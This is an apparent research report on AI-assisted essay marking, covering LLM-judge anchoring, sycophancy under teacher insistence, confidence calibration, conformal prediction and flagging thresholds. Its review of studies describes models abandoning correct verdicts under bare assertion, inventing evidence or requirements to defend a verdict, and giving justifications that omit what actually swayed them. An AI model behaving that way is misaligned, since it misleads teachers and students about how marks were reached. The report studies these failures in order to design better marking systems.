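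Appeals to authority matter especially in marking because the teacher is an authority. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors to simulated students who held a misconception and pushed for agreement. Both models gave in about 14% of the time. When the student cited notes, a textbook or an instructor, the rates were 16.8% for GPT-5.2 and 15.3% for Claude, and the student's apparent confidence made little difference. One suspected cause is training on people's preferences, which can reward agreement over correction. The models were also poor at detecting the fault. GPT-5.2, as one of two automated judges, passed all 322 of its own replies that the final labels counted as failures.

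### Marking with a score in view

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing an earlier score changes the score a model gives. Eight models scored 20 AI-written texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note giving an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from between 0 and 3.99. Seven gave lower scores when they saw the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly moved. This is the nearest experiment to giving a model the same student script with a high teacher's mark, a low one and none. No published study appears to have done that, though an institution could easily run the test itself.

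The note also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number, so the earlier score may not account for the whole drop. Because every earlier score was low, the experiment can't show whether a high one raises a mark. On one summary, GPT-4.1 averaged 4.25 without an earlier score and 3.82 with one, when the earlier scores averaged about 2.5. As a rough comparison with people, that is a weight of advice of 0.24, not far below the 0.30 typical of human judges. If a high mark had the same weight, an assistant that would have given 61 would give about 64 after seeing the teacher's 72.

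Simple instructions did not solve the problem. On the same summary, the drop was 0.46 points with a warning to disregard earlier scores and 0.43 without it. Asking for an analysis of each criterion first increased the drop to 0.63.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also ran a test that resembles checking a teacher's marks. GPT-4.1 re-examined marketing messages that an older model had classified, some of them wrongly, and that humans had labelled correctly. It corrected 21.6% of the older model's errors when it could not see the older model's labels, but only 11.3% when it could. When the researchers showed it wrong labels for messages that the older model had classified correctly, it adopted them in 10% of the cases it had got right without a label. A warning worked better here and removed the measured loss of accuracy. The researchers recommend the safer course of leaving the earlier score out,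 which in marking means storing the assistant's mark before it sees the teacher's.

A wrong mark scheme can do more damage than a wrong mark, because it affects every script. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, five models marked short physics answers after being given no solution, the correct solution or a deliberately false one. The average error of their combined marks was 12.7% of the available marks with no solution, 8.3% with the correct one and 31.6% with the false one. The prompt told the models to mark strictly against the solution, so some of the error with the false one came from following instructions. Even with the false solution, the models ranked the answers fairly well. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 when they had no solution.

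Giving a model tools to check the facts doesn't protect it either. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models tools to inspect work done by AI agents, such as a database that an agent had moved. They then added a false note saying a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. With the note, a model reversed up to 40% of the verdicts it had got right without it. In most of the two Claude models' reversals (67% and 75%), the model investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words, and then deferred to the note.

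In tests on one of the Claude models, a note saying that an essay had a fault affected the model far more than a note asking it to check for the fault. A teacher who wants an honest second reading should ask whether the essay considers opposing evidence, rather than say that it does.

### Evidence and insistence

A teacher's mark is evidence about the essay, so ignoring it completely would also be a mistake. The assistant should keep its own mark, based on what it found in the essay, separate from its best estimate of the deserved mark, which takes account of everything it knows, including what the teacher thinks. Under the earlier assumptions, the compressed machine's 61 and the group average together give an estimate of 63.6, and learning of the teacher's 72 raises it to 69.1. A more accurate machine should adjust its estimate less. If its typical error were 3 marks, the same 72 would raise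 its estimate only from 61.3 to 63.9.

If the teacher then repeats the 72 more firmly, the estimate should stay where it is, because the second statement contains the same errors as the first. Rereading the essay is different, since part of a marker's error changes from one reading to the next. If the errors of the two readings correlate at 0.8, their average has an error variance of 25 × (1 + 0.8)/2 = 22.5 instead of 25, and a second 72 raises the compressed machine's estimate to 69.3. An assistant that mistook each repetition for the view of another marker would move much further:

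| The teacher has said 72 | Correct estimate | Estimate if each statement counts as a new marker |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Twice | 69.1 | 70.3 |
| Three times | 69.1 | 70.8 |

In the last column, the essay becomes a First because the teacher has said so twice.

Real models can respond even more strongly to insistence, depending heavily on its wording. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, challenged eight models' answers to multiple-choice questions with a rival answer. When the challenge asked a model to assess the rival answer but gave no reasons, the models adopted it 24.1% of the time. When it just asserted, also without reasons, that the answer should be the rival one, they adopted it 84.5% of the time and gave up three-quarters of their correct answers. Adding full reasoning to the request for an assessment raised the rate to 56.1%, still far below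 the rate for the bare assertion.

The models were best at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw both answers side by side and no user took a side. The share of wrong answers they corrected then exceeded the share of right answers they abandoned by 24.6 percentage points, compared with 17.1 for the bare assertion. These were 2024 and 2025 models, and essays, unlike the test questions, have no answer key. But a marking assistant could use the same method by giving a fresh run of the model both marks, with the reasons for each and no names attached.

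### Three replies to the 61

The assistant's mark of 61 consisted of 13 for argument, 15 for evidence, 16 for structure and 17 for language. Its response to the teacher's objection should depend on what the objection contains.

Suppose the teacher writes, "I've marked these essays for twenty years, and this is a First." The assistant's own mark should stay at 61. Its confidence should not change either, because it has already taken the 72 into account and, on the earlier assumptions, puts the chance that 72 is the closer mark at 74%. Twenty years' experience may be a reason to expect smaller errors from this teacher, but the assistant should count it only once. The assistant should record both marks and note that the teacher confirmed the 72 without giving a new reason. It should not record that it agreed. The teacher can still award the 72.

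Now suppose the assistant gave only 13 for argument because the essay reaches no firm conclusion, and the teacher points to a line in the mark scheme that lets students conclude that the evidence is mixed. The assistant can read that line and the essay's last page. If the teacher is right, it should mark the argument again. Say the 13 becomes 18, which makes the total 66. The assistant should not raise the mark further, because the teacher's reason accounts for only five of the eleven marks in dispute.

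The assistant can be more confident in the 66 than it was in the 61, but it should be less confident in the argument marks it gave the rest of the class, because it may have misread the same line there. It should mark those essays again, or only students whose teachers objected will benefit. The record should keep both the 61 and the 66, with the line that explains the change. The 66 may still be biased, since a teacher who believes in the 72 will look for errors that lowered the assistant's mark and overlook any that raised it. Marking the essay again with the corrected reading of the scheme, but without showing the assistant the 72, could catch both kinds of error.

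In the third case, the assistant took off 3 marks for evidence and 5 for argument because the essay never discusses an important second source. The teacher replies, "The second source was not on the reading list." If that is true, the essay should get all eight marks back. The assistant has no copy of the list, but the teacher is much better placed to know and a colleague could check, so the assistant should accept the statement for the purpose of marking. It should still give the mark as 69 if the source was not on the list and 61 if it was, because it can be only as confident in the 69 as it is in the teacher's statement. The record should attribute the statement to the teacher so that a moderator can verify it. The same allowance should apply to everyone in the class.

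A teacher can settle what the course required, but not every question of fact. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that a tutor may defer to an instructor's conventions. They object only when the tutor endorses a misconception. If the teacher defends the mark of 72 by misreporting a published study's findings, the assistant should point out the error.

### Stubbornness and invented reasons

An assistant can also keep a 61 that it should change. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, models kept about a third of their wrong answers even after reading full reasoning for the right one. Models that resisted bad arguments often resisted good ones too. Given full reasoning, GPT-4.1 abandoned only 23.5% of its right answers but corrected only 49% of its wrong ones, while Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 80.3% and corrected 91.6%. Newer models may be better at telling good arguments from bad. Pulipaka and colleagues found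 no case of a model refusing to revise its position when the evidence warranted it. However, their example of such evidence is a colleague's verified admission of guilt, which is much easier to recognise than a misread criterion.

Telling an assistant to disregard other people's verdicts makes it more stubborn. When Brown and colleagues gave one of the Claude models such an instruction, false notes overturned 5% of its right verdicts instead of 18%, but true notes corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts instead of 30%. Whether this is a good trade depends on $p$, the proportion of objections that are right. For every hundred objections, the net gain in right verdicts is

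$$30p - 18(1-p) \quad \text{without the instruction, and} \quad 12p - 5(1-p) \quad \text{with it.}$$

The first is larger when $p$ is above 13/31, or about 42%. On these figures, a teacher whose objections are usually right would get more accurate verdicts from the model that is more easily swayed. But much of that accuracy would come from copying the teacher, who would learn nothing from the copied verdicts. Brown and colleagues attribute only about a third of the helpful corrections to better investigation.

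The reasons an assistant gives are a poor guide to why it changed or kept its mark. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that models' written justifications seldom mention the labels that shifted their verdicts, and that "expert" was the most influential label. Kim and Khashabi found that models that gave way rarely apologised, and changed or dropped their original reasoning to fit the new answer. An assistant could also fit its reasons to its first mark when defending it. Almost any essay has some further weakness that would seem to justify a 61, and Brown and colleagues found models inventing evidence or requirements to support a verdict.

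One remedy is to have the machine settle its evidence before it chooses a mark. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small open models to compare pairs of summaries under misleading labels, then revealed the true labels. The models changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. Asking them to consider each criterion first made little difference. But when they had to write notes with quotations, lock those notes and score from them alone, they changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts. This may be partly because they declared many more ties, which leave less to reverse.

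For the essay, the assistant would store its notes and quotations for each criterion along with the mark of 61. When the teacher objects, it can use those notes to defend the mark. It may also report a weakness it had missed, provided it quotes the passage and admits that it found the weakness only after the objection. If the notes don't support the 13 for argument, the mark should change even if the teacher's objection was bad.

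## Deciding when a disagreement is worth raising

An assistant that has marked an essay independently and reached a different mark from the teacher's still has to decide whether to mention it. A flag costs the teacher time. It can also do damage, because teachers move towards machine marks even when those marks are wrong. The assistant should therefore raise a flag only when the expected benefit exceeds both costs together:

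$$p\,c\,B > t + (1-p)\,w\,H$$

On the left, $p$ is the probability that the teacher's mark contains a consequential error, $c$ is the chance that the teacher corrects such an error after a flag, and $B$ is the benefit of correcting it. On the right, $t$ is the teacher's time, $w$ is the chance that the flag leads the teacher to abandon a sound mark, and $H$ is the harm of abandoning it.

Suppose a university counts an error as consequential if it is ten marks or more, the width of a degree class, and would spend two hours of a teacher's time to prevent one. Rereading an essay takes ten minutes. After a flag, the teacher corrects a real error 60% of the time and spoils a sound mark 5% of the time. In minutes, the rule becomes

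$$p \times 0.6 \times 120 > 10 + (1-p) \times 0.05 \times 120$$

which holds when $p$ is above 16/78, or about 21%.

These figures are invented, and the threshold depends on them. If the teacher wrongly changed a sound mark after 20% of mistaken flags instead of 5%, the threshold would rise to 35%. The threshold is much lower for a flag that the teacher can check quickly. If the four criterion marks don't seem to add up to the recorded total, checking takes a minute and carries almost no risk that the teacher will wrongly change a sound mark. If the teacher would correct 95% of such errors, the threshold is just under 1%.

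For the essay with marks of 72 and 61, the formula that combined the two marks also gives the chance that the 72 is wrong by ten marks or more:

| Machine that gave the 61 | Chance that the 72 is wrong by 10 or more | Above 21%? |
|---|---|---|
| None (teacher's mark only) | 3.8% | No |
| Compressed | 4.0% | No |
| As accurate as the teacher | 11% | No |
| More accurate (typical error of 3) | 22% | Just |

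The compressed machine's mark of 61 hardly changes the chance of a serious error. Its mark would have to fall to about 44 to justify a flag on its own, which would happen for roughly one in 5,000 essays the teacher marks at 72.

The university might instead count any wrong degree class as consequential. On the same assumptions, a 72 has a 54% chance of being an undeserved First before any machine has read the essay. The rule still wouldn't call for a flag on every 72, because most of these errors are only a few marks and a teacher who rereads the essay can't reliably find them, so $c$ would be far below 60%. A university that worries about borderline essays should have a second person mark all of them, whatever mark the assistant gives.

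Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, worked out similar break-even points for automated decisions in areas such as fraud and equipment failure. As the cost of missing a real case rose from 5 to 50 times that of a false alarm, the highest cost at which a human review still saved money rose from 0.82 to 4.35 times the cost of a false alarm. The savings disappeared if reviewers were wrong in more than about 18% of cases.

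### Why large gaps mostly produce false alarms

A simpler rule would flag every essay on which the two marks differ by ten or more. It needs no probabilities, and a gap of that size looks serious. But under the assumptions used for the compressed machine, only about 45 teacher's marks in 1,000 are wrong by ten marks or more, and the machine's own errors and compression create many more gaps than that:

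| | Gap of 10 or more | Smaller gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's mark wrong by 10 or more | 27 | 18 | 45 |
| Teacher's mark closer than that | 248 | 707 | 955 |
| Total | 275 | 725 | 1,000 |

The rule flags 275 essays, and 90% of the flags are false alarms. Rereading all 275 would take the teacher 46 hours. At the rates assumed above, the teacher would correct about 16 serious errors and wrongly change about 12 sound marks. The rule would also miss 18 of the 45 errors.

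The rarer real errors are, the worse this gets. If a share $\pi$ of the teacher's marks contain a serious error, and the rule flags a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here $s$ is about 0.6 and $f$ is about 0.26. If only one mark in a hundred were seriously wrong, 98% of the flags would be false alarms. An uncompressed machine with a typical error of 3 marks would do much better. In the original thousand essays, the same rule would flag 86, and 32 of those flags (37%) would be right, which is well above the 21% threshold.

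Teachers who check the disagreements an assistant raises and keep finding nothing wrong will probably stop checking. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this pattern with safety alarms. Designers set the thresholds very low to miss as little as possible, so most alarms are false, and operators trust the system less and respond more slowly and less often. Researchers call this the cry wolf phenomenon. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports that people did worse at a mine-detection task with an automated detector that raised many false alarms than they did unaided. It recommends telling users how many false alarms to expect.

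The evidence from driving is more mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that some simulator studies found drivers complied less with warning systems that gave more false alarms, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. None of this research involved teachers. But if the effect carries over to marking, each false flag makes the teacher less likely to act on the next true one, and the rule doesn't account for this.

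### Four ways to estimate confidence

To apply the rule, the assistant needs an estimate of $p$, the chance that the teacher is wrong. Most research has instead estimated the chance that the machine is right, usually for selective marking, in which the machine marks the work it is confident about and a human marks the rest.

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for one along with its mark. A developer can also run the model several times with some randomness and count how often it gives the same answer. A third method uses the probabilities a language model calculates for each possible next token (a small unit of text) to see how much probability it put on "yes" rather than "no". Finally, a developer can train a separate estimator on answers with known marks to predict when the model is likely to be wrong.

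Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, compared the first three methods. Seven open models decided whether students' answers met a marking criterion, yes or no, in three collections of science answers. The repeated-sampling method used five runs. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the verdicts into ten groups by confidence and calculated

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\bigr|$$

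where $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. This expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 if, for example, 80% of the verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Self-reported confidence had the lowest error, 0.166, followed by repeated sampling at 0.229 and token probabilities at 0.235.

Even the best of the three methods for measuring a model's confidence was not very good. The models were right about three-quarters of the time, but 86% of the self-reported and token-based confidences were above 0.8. All five runs agreed on 89.5% of verdicts, so repeated sampling seldom revealed any doubt. For the four larger models, self-reported confidence was higher for a right verdict than for a wrong one only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

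Selective marking depends on separating right verdicts from wrong ones. When at most 5% of accepted verdicts could be wrong, Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues could accept only about 11% to 20% of verdicts on short answers in the best runs. On long chemistry answers, which are closer to essays, they could accept an average of under 4% of the larger models' verdicts, even with an error limit of 10%.

### Well calibrated but useless

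A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help in choosing which marks to check. If a model is right 81% of the time and always reports 81% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but every answer gets the same score. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) reports almost exactly this problem in a small model that answered reading-comprehension questions. The model's self-reported confidence had a calibration error of only 0.07, but no confidence threshold could select a set of answers that were 90% right.

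An estimator trained on the model's internal state, the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes, had a calibration error of 0.22, three times that of the self-reported scores, but it separated right answers from wrong ones far better. A simple rescaling of its scores then reduced the calibration error to 0.006. Rescaling can't help the self-reported scores in the same way, because it doesn't change how the answers rank.

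*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) first rescaled all its confidence scores against human marks, and this changed which method looked best. Repeated sampling then had a lower calibration error (0.029) than self-report (0.051), and token probabilities again came last. The paper's trained estimator combined all three signals with the length of the answer and a measure of ambiguity, based on how often human markers had given different marks within a group of answers with similar meanings.

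The model in that study marked 70.4% of all the answers correctly. When the estimator sent the least certain 40% to humans, about 90% of the remaining marks were right. For every hundred answers, the number of wrong marks that no human reviewed therefore fell from about 30 to 6. Nearly 60% of the marks sent to humans were wrong, so they were well worth reviewing.

| Task | Source of confidence | Share accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
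|---|---|---|---|
| Short science answers (Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, best runs) | Self-report | 11.5% to 19.5% | 95% |
| Short science answers (Cong and colleagues) | Trained estimator | 60% | 90% |
| Reading questions (Alves and Vermeersch) | Self-report | 0% | 90% |
| Reading questions, familiar collections | Trained estimator | 62% | 95% |
| Reading questions, new collections | Trained estimator | 21% | 95% |

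Trained estimators do best in this table, but they need answers with known marks, and their advantage shrinks on unfamiliar material. The 21% in the last row is optimistic, because Alves and Vermeersch chose the threshold using the same new answers they tested it on.

### Confidence in essay marks

When three AI models marked university essays, their self-reported confidence did not help identify the larger errors. Corsi and colleagues asked each model for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with every mark, and each gave nearly the same rating every time. Claude's ratings averaged 60, GPT's 76.5 and Gemini's 88, with standard deviations of 3 to 5.4 points. Claude's ratings had no relationship with the size of its errors. GPT and Gemini were slightly more confident when their errors were larger, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.05.

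The results for science answers look better than this partly because "best calibrated" sounds like a stronger result than it is. If confidence ratings are roughly normally distributed, a 63% chance of giving a right verdict higher confidence than a wrong one corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2 between confidence and correctness. Confidence was therefore a weak signal of correctness in the science study, compared with no signal in the other.

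The tasks also differ. A confidence of 80% has a clear meaning for a yes-or-no verdict, which is either right or wrong, but a much less clear one for a mark of 61, unless the prompt explains how close to the reference mark counts as right. Compression of the marks could matter too. If a model can't distinguish a First from an upper second and gives both a mark in the low 60s, its confidence ratings can't show which of the two it has marked badly. Some of the apparent machine errors on the essays may also have been human errors, which no machine's confidence rating could have predicted. Nobody has tested these explanations against one another, and the studies also used different models.

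An institution could avoid some of the ambiguity by asking the assistant a narrower question, such as how likely the reference mark is to be within five marks of 61. It would still have to check the answers against essays with known marks.

### A range of plausible marks

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible marks, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Karim, Wang and Yuan (2025) applied it to essays in *Beyond the Score*. The method needs a model that gives a probability for every possible mark, and a calibration set of marked essays that the model was not trained on.

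Suppose the calibration set has 99 essays. For each one, the institution looks up the probability that the model gave to the known mark and subtracts it from 1. The result is a misfit score, which is high when the known mark surprised the model. The institution then sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th lowest as its threshold. Say this is 0.88. For a new essay, the set contains every mark with a misfit of 0.88 or less, which means every mark with a probability of at least 0.12. On a scale with seven permitted marks, the model might give these probabilities:

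| Mark | 55 | 58 | 61 | 65 | 68 | 72 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The set of plausible marks is then 58, 61, 65 and 68.

The guarantee comes from ranking the misfit scores. If the new essay comes from the same source as the other 99, its misfit score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the right mark. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor model produces larger sets.

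Karim and colleagues trained small open models on three collections of essays, aiming to produce sets of possible marks that would include the human mark 90% of the time. The sets came close to that target, including it 88% to 95% of the time. On an 11-point scale, they averaged 2.7 to 3.5 marks. In one collection with only three bands, low, medium and high, one model's sets averaged 2.3 bands, so a teacher would have learned very little from them.

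The teacher's 72 lies outside the set in the example, but that alone is not enough reason to flag it. If the calibration marks came from ordinary teachers, about 10% of ordinary teachers' marks will fall outside the sets by design. Flagging all of them would produce about 100 flags per 1,000 essays, even if the teachers had made few serious errors.

### What breaks the guarantee

The argument about ranks fails if the new essay comes from a different source, such as another question or another year's students. Corsi and colleagues found that accuracy differed between universities, so sets calibrated on Cambridge essays would probably miss the right mark too often at Manchester Metropolitan. Alves and Vermeersch saw a similar failure with their estimator. The threshold at which 95% of accepted answers were right on familiar material gave only 88% on new collections.

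The guarantee covers only marks like those in the calibration set, so it doesn't correct for unreliable reference marks. If one generous lecturer marked all 99 essays, the sets will contain that lecturer's mark 90% of the time, even if a panel of experts would have marked the work lower.

The 90% is also an average over all essays. Suppose one essay in five deserves a First, and the sets contain the right mark for 98% of the other essays but only 58% of the Firsts. The overall coverage is still 90%. Singh and colleagues tested for this problem in 15 datasets where one outcome was rarer than the other, such as a fraudulent payment or a failed truck component. With a target of 90%, the sets for cases with the rarer outcome contained it only 30.5% of the time on average, and less than 1% in the worst dataset. A marking model that compresses its marks would probably fail in the same way on the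 best and weakest essays.

The usual remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each outcome. This raised average coverage of the rarer outcome to 92.2%, but it increased the share of cases without a single clear answer from 12.5% to 38.3%. For essays, an institution could set a threshold for each degree class. It would need at least nine calibration essays in a class to guarantee 90% coverage, and many more for a stable threshold. That many can be hard to find. Corsi and colleagues had only five Third-class essays from Cambridge, and by chance none landed in the calibration set.

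Even separate thresholds guarantee coverage only for a class as a whole, not for an individual student or for students who share a first language.

### Doubting the teacher's mark

All these methods estimate how far to trust the machine's mark. The decision to flag a disagreement should depend on how likely the teacher is to be wrong when the two marks differ, which is a different probability even in the simplest case. Suppose a teacher judges 97% of yes-or-no criteria correctly, the assistant is right on 95% of those it is confident about, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 confident verdicts, they will disagree about 77 times. The teacher will be wrong in about 28 of these disagreements and the assistant in about 49, so the assistant is right only 37% of the time when this teacher disagrees with a confident verdict. If the assistant's accuracy were 75%, closer to that of the models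 that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested, it would be right in only 8% of disagreements.

With marks out of 100, the two probabilities can differ more. If an essay deserves 66, the assistant's mark of 61 is wrong, but the teacher's 72 isn't wrong by enough to matter. Or the assistant may be unable to tell whether an essay deserves 60 or 68, but notice that the teacher's comments suggest a page went unread. It should then flag this, even though it has little confidence in its own mark.

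To estimate the second probability directly, an institution could ask several experts to re-mark the essays from a sample of past disagreements without seeing either mark. It could then count how often the teacher was seriously wrong in each kind of disagreement. If this happened in 20 out of 200 large gaps with no specific evidence behind them, the rate would be 10%, with a range of uncertainty from about 7% to 15%. The whole range is below the 21% threshold, so the assistant should not raise gaps of that kind. The rate for disagreements involving missing pages or wrong totals might easily exceed their much lower threshold.

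A trained estimator could learn from the same sample to predict whether the teacher's mark was seriously wrong, instead of whether the machine's mark was right. But examples of serious errors would be slow to collect. If 45 marks in 1,000 are seriously wrong, experts would have to re-mark 1,000 ordinary essays to find 45 errors. Re-marking only the essays where the teacher and the assistant disagree would find errors faster, but the estimator would learn nothing about the mistakes they both make.

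## What to show the teacher, and in what order

When an assistant has good grounds to question a mark, the university must decide what the teacher sees and when. For the essay that the teacher marked 72 and the assistant marked 61, the university has four options. The system can show the 61 beside the essay before the teacher reads it. It can show the 61 only after the teacher enters the 72. It can keep both marks sealed until both are complete. Or the assistant can point out a problem in the essay without giving a number.

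### Four orders of disclosure

Exam boards studied how one marker's judgement affects another's long before machines marked scripts. In *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (Vidal Rodeiro, 2007), two senior examiners re-marked GCSE English scripts, each worth 40 marks. Each examiner marked 100 scripts with the original marks and comments removed, and 100 with them visible.

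| | Originals hidden | Originals visible |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap from the original mark | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Exact agreement | 3% | 36% |
| Average mark compared with the original | +3.2 | +0.7 |

When they couldn't see the original marks, these examiners were about three marks more generous than the original markers. Most of that difference disappeared when they could see them. Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, also found that hiding earlier marks and comments considerably changed how closely examiners agreed. Anchoring is one explanation. Another, which Vidal Rodeiro also considers, is that the comments drew attention to real merits that the second examiner would have missed. Examiners saw the marks and comments together, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

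Examiners marked five or six scripts an hour whether or not they could see the earlier mark, but seeing it reduced the number of disputes. The principal examiner had to settle any difference of more than 10% of the available marks, which meant 51.5% of the senior examiners' scripts when the earlier marks were hidden and 11.5% when they were visible. A university that shows the machine mark first should expect a similar drop in disputes, partly because anchoring hides disagreement.

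If the teacher marks first, the AI's mark has less influence on them, but it still has some. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants saw an anchoring number either before or after the information they needed for an estimate. On average, their estimates lay 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68% when it came afterwards. If an essay deserved 72 and the anchor was 61, those figures would correspond to marks of 66.6 and 68.5.

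Experts who have already made a decision may rarely change it after seeing an AI's. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's findings at once, and eight saw them only after making provisional decisions. When the AI reported a finding, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second 65%. The second group revised only 70 of 10,560 provisional decisions, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI, although the AI was more accurate than they were. This group was also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Deciding first took no extra time.

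On the findings where radiologists usually agree, seeing the AI's verdict immediately raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when the AI was wrong. The groups were small, but other work has similar results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that experts who decide first are less likely to use AI advice, even when it is better than their own judgement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed a similar experiment and concluded that deciding first can improve people's reliance on AI without necessarily helping them recognise when the AI's judgement is better than their own.

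Hiding each mark until both are recorded keeps the two readings independent. The London School of Economics makes this double-blind marking its default for two human examiners (*Marking and moderation*). The main obstacle is usually staffing. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) notes that marking every script twice would need twice as many examiners, and it mentions software as a possible second marker. An assistant can provide the second mark with little extra staff time, but discussing the differences can still take long. In *Marking the markers* (Rutherford, Pritchard and colleagues, 2026), six Cardiff academics marked 25 essays privately, then revealed and justified their marks for each criterion. This took about 45 minutes an essay. Their marks for a criterion sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points, but one marker observed that they often agreed on the feedback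 and differed only on the number.

A flag without a number gives the teacher no figure to move towards, but it can still influence their mark. *Examiners' annotations* cites Laming's suggestion that earlier markers' annotations are influential where the mark scheme leaves an examiner uncertain, which happens often with essays. If most flags turn out to concern generous marks, teachers will also learn that a flag means the mark should be lower.

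| Order | Anchoring | Teacher's workload | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine mark first | Strongest | One reading and few visible disputes | The teacher's mark is never independent |
| Teacher first, then machine | Weaker, but the teacher may cling to the first mark | One reading, plus a look at the machine mark | The teacher's first mark is independent if the system stores it |
| Both sealed | None until both marks exist | One reading, plus time to settle large gaps | Both marks are independent |
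| Flag without a number | No number to follow, but attention shifts | Rereading of flagged passages only | The teacher's first mark is independent, but a revised one is not |

A university can combine these. The teacher and the assistant mark separately, and the system stores both marks. If the disagreement is worth raising, the system shows the teacher the passage in question first, and the assistant's 61 only after the teacher has reread it. None of these experiments tested that combination, but it avoids anchoring the teacher to the assistant's mark early on, without hiding that mark permanently.

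### Making the teacher commit or pause

Cognitive forcing is designers' term for steps that make people think before they accept advice. The best-known test is Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which analysed data from 199 online participants. They saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to click to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

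| Share of answers identifying the ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong answer accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, but it didn't improve overall accuracy, and people without an AI still did far better on the meals that the AI got wrong. There was no detectable difference between the three kinds of forcing. For marking, a short delay might therefore work as well as a full provisional mark, although only the provisional mark records what the teacher thought.

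Teachers may resist strict versions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which the steps that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), found mixed results for such interventions in general, including several that were neutral or harmful.

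Making teachers record a judgement before they see the assistant's mark can also make a mistake harder to correct. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, their main evidence and their confidence before they see a language model's output. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the model or entrench a wrong first judgement. A teacher who has to write down a reason for the 72 may defend the mark more stubbornly, but the assistant can then respond to that reason.

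The screen should also make it easy for the teacher to say they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice nearly eliminated participants' willingness to suspend judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. A teacher who can't decide between 61 and 72 needs an "ask a colleague" button as prominent as the ones for keeping or changing the mark.

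### Why explanations persuade when the machine is wrong

Explaining the 61 might help the teacher judge it. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations at Carnegie Mellon University on a task related to marking. Forty-seven trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether tutors' praise of students was effective. Praise counted as effective if it recognised something specific, such as effort, instead of just saying "good job". Each participant judged 20 replies with each of five interfaces. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 80%, so four of its 20 verdicts were wrong.

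In the table, the first figure in each pair is for tutors and the second for non-tutors. Chen and colleagues define over-reliance as errors made when the AI was wrong, and under-reliance as errors made when it was right.

| Interface | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% / 54% | 25% / 22% | 70% / 71% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Verdict only | 66% / 76% | 21% / 13% | 70% / 74% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
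| Verdict and written reasoning | 75% / 80% | 16% / 12% | 73% / 75% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65% / 79% | 20% / 10% | 71% / 76% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
| Verdict, reasoning and highlighting | 72% / 84% | 16% / 8% | 73% / 77% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

The figures without AI are a baseline, because people often got those replies wrong by themselves. Written reasoning increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, while highlighting had no detectable effect on either. Neither kind of explanation detectably improved accuracy, people took longer with both, and no group matched the AI's 80% accuracy.

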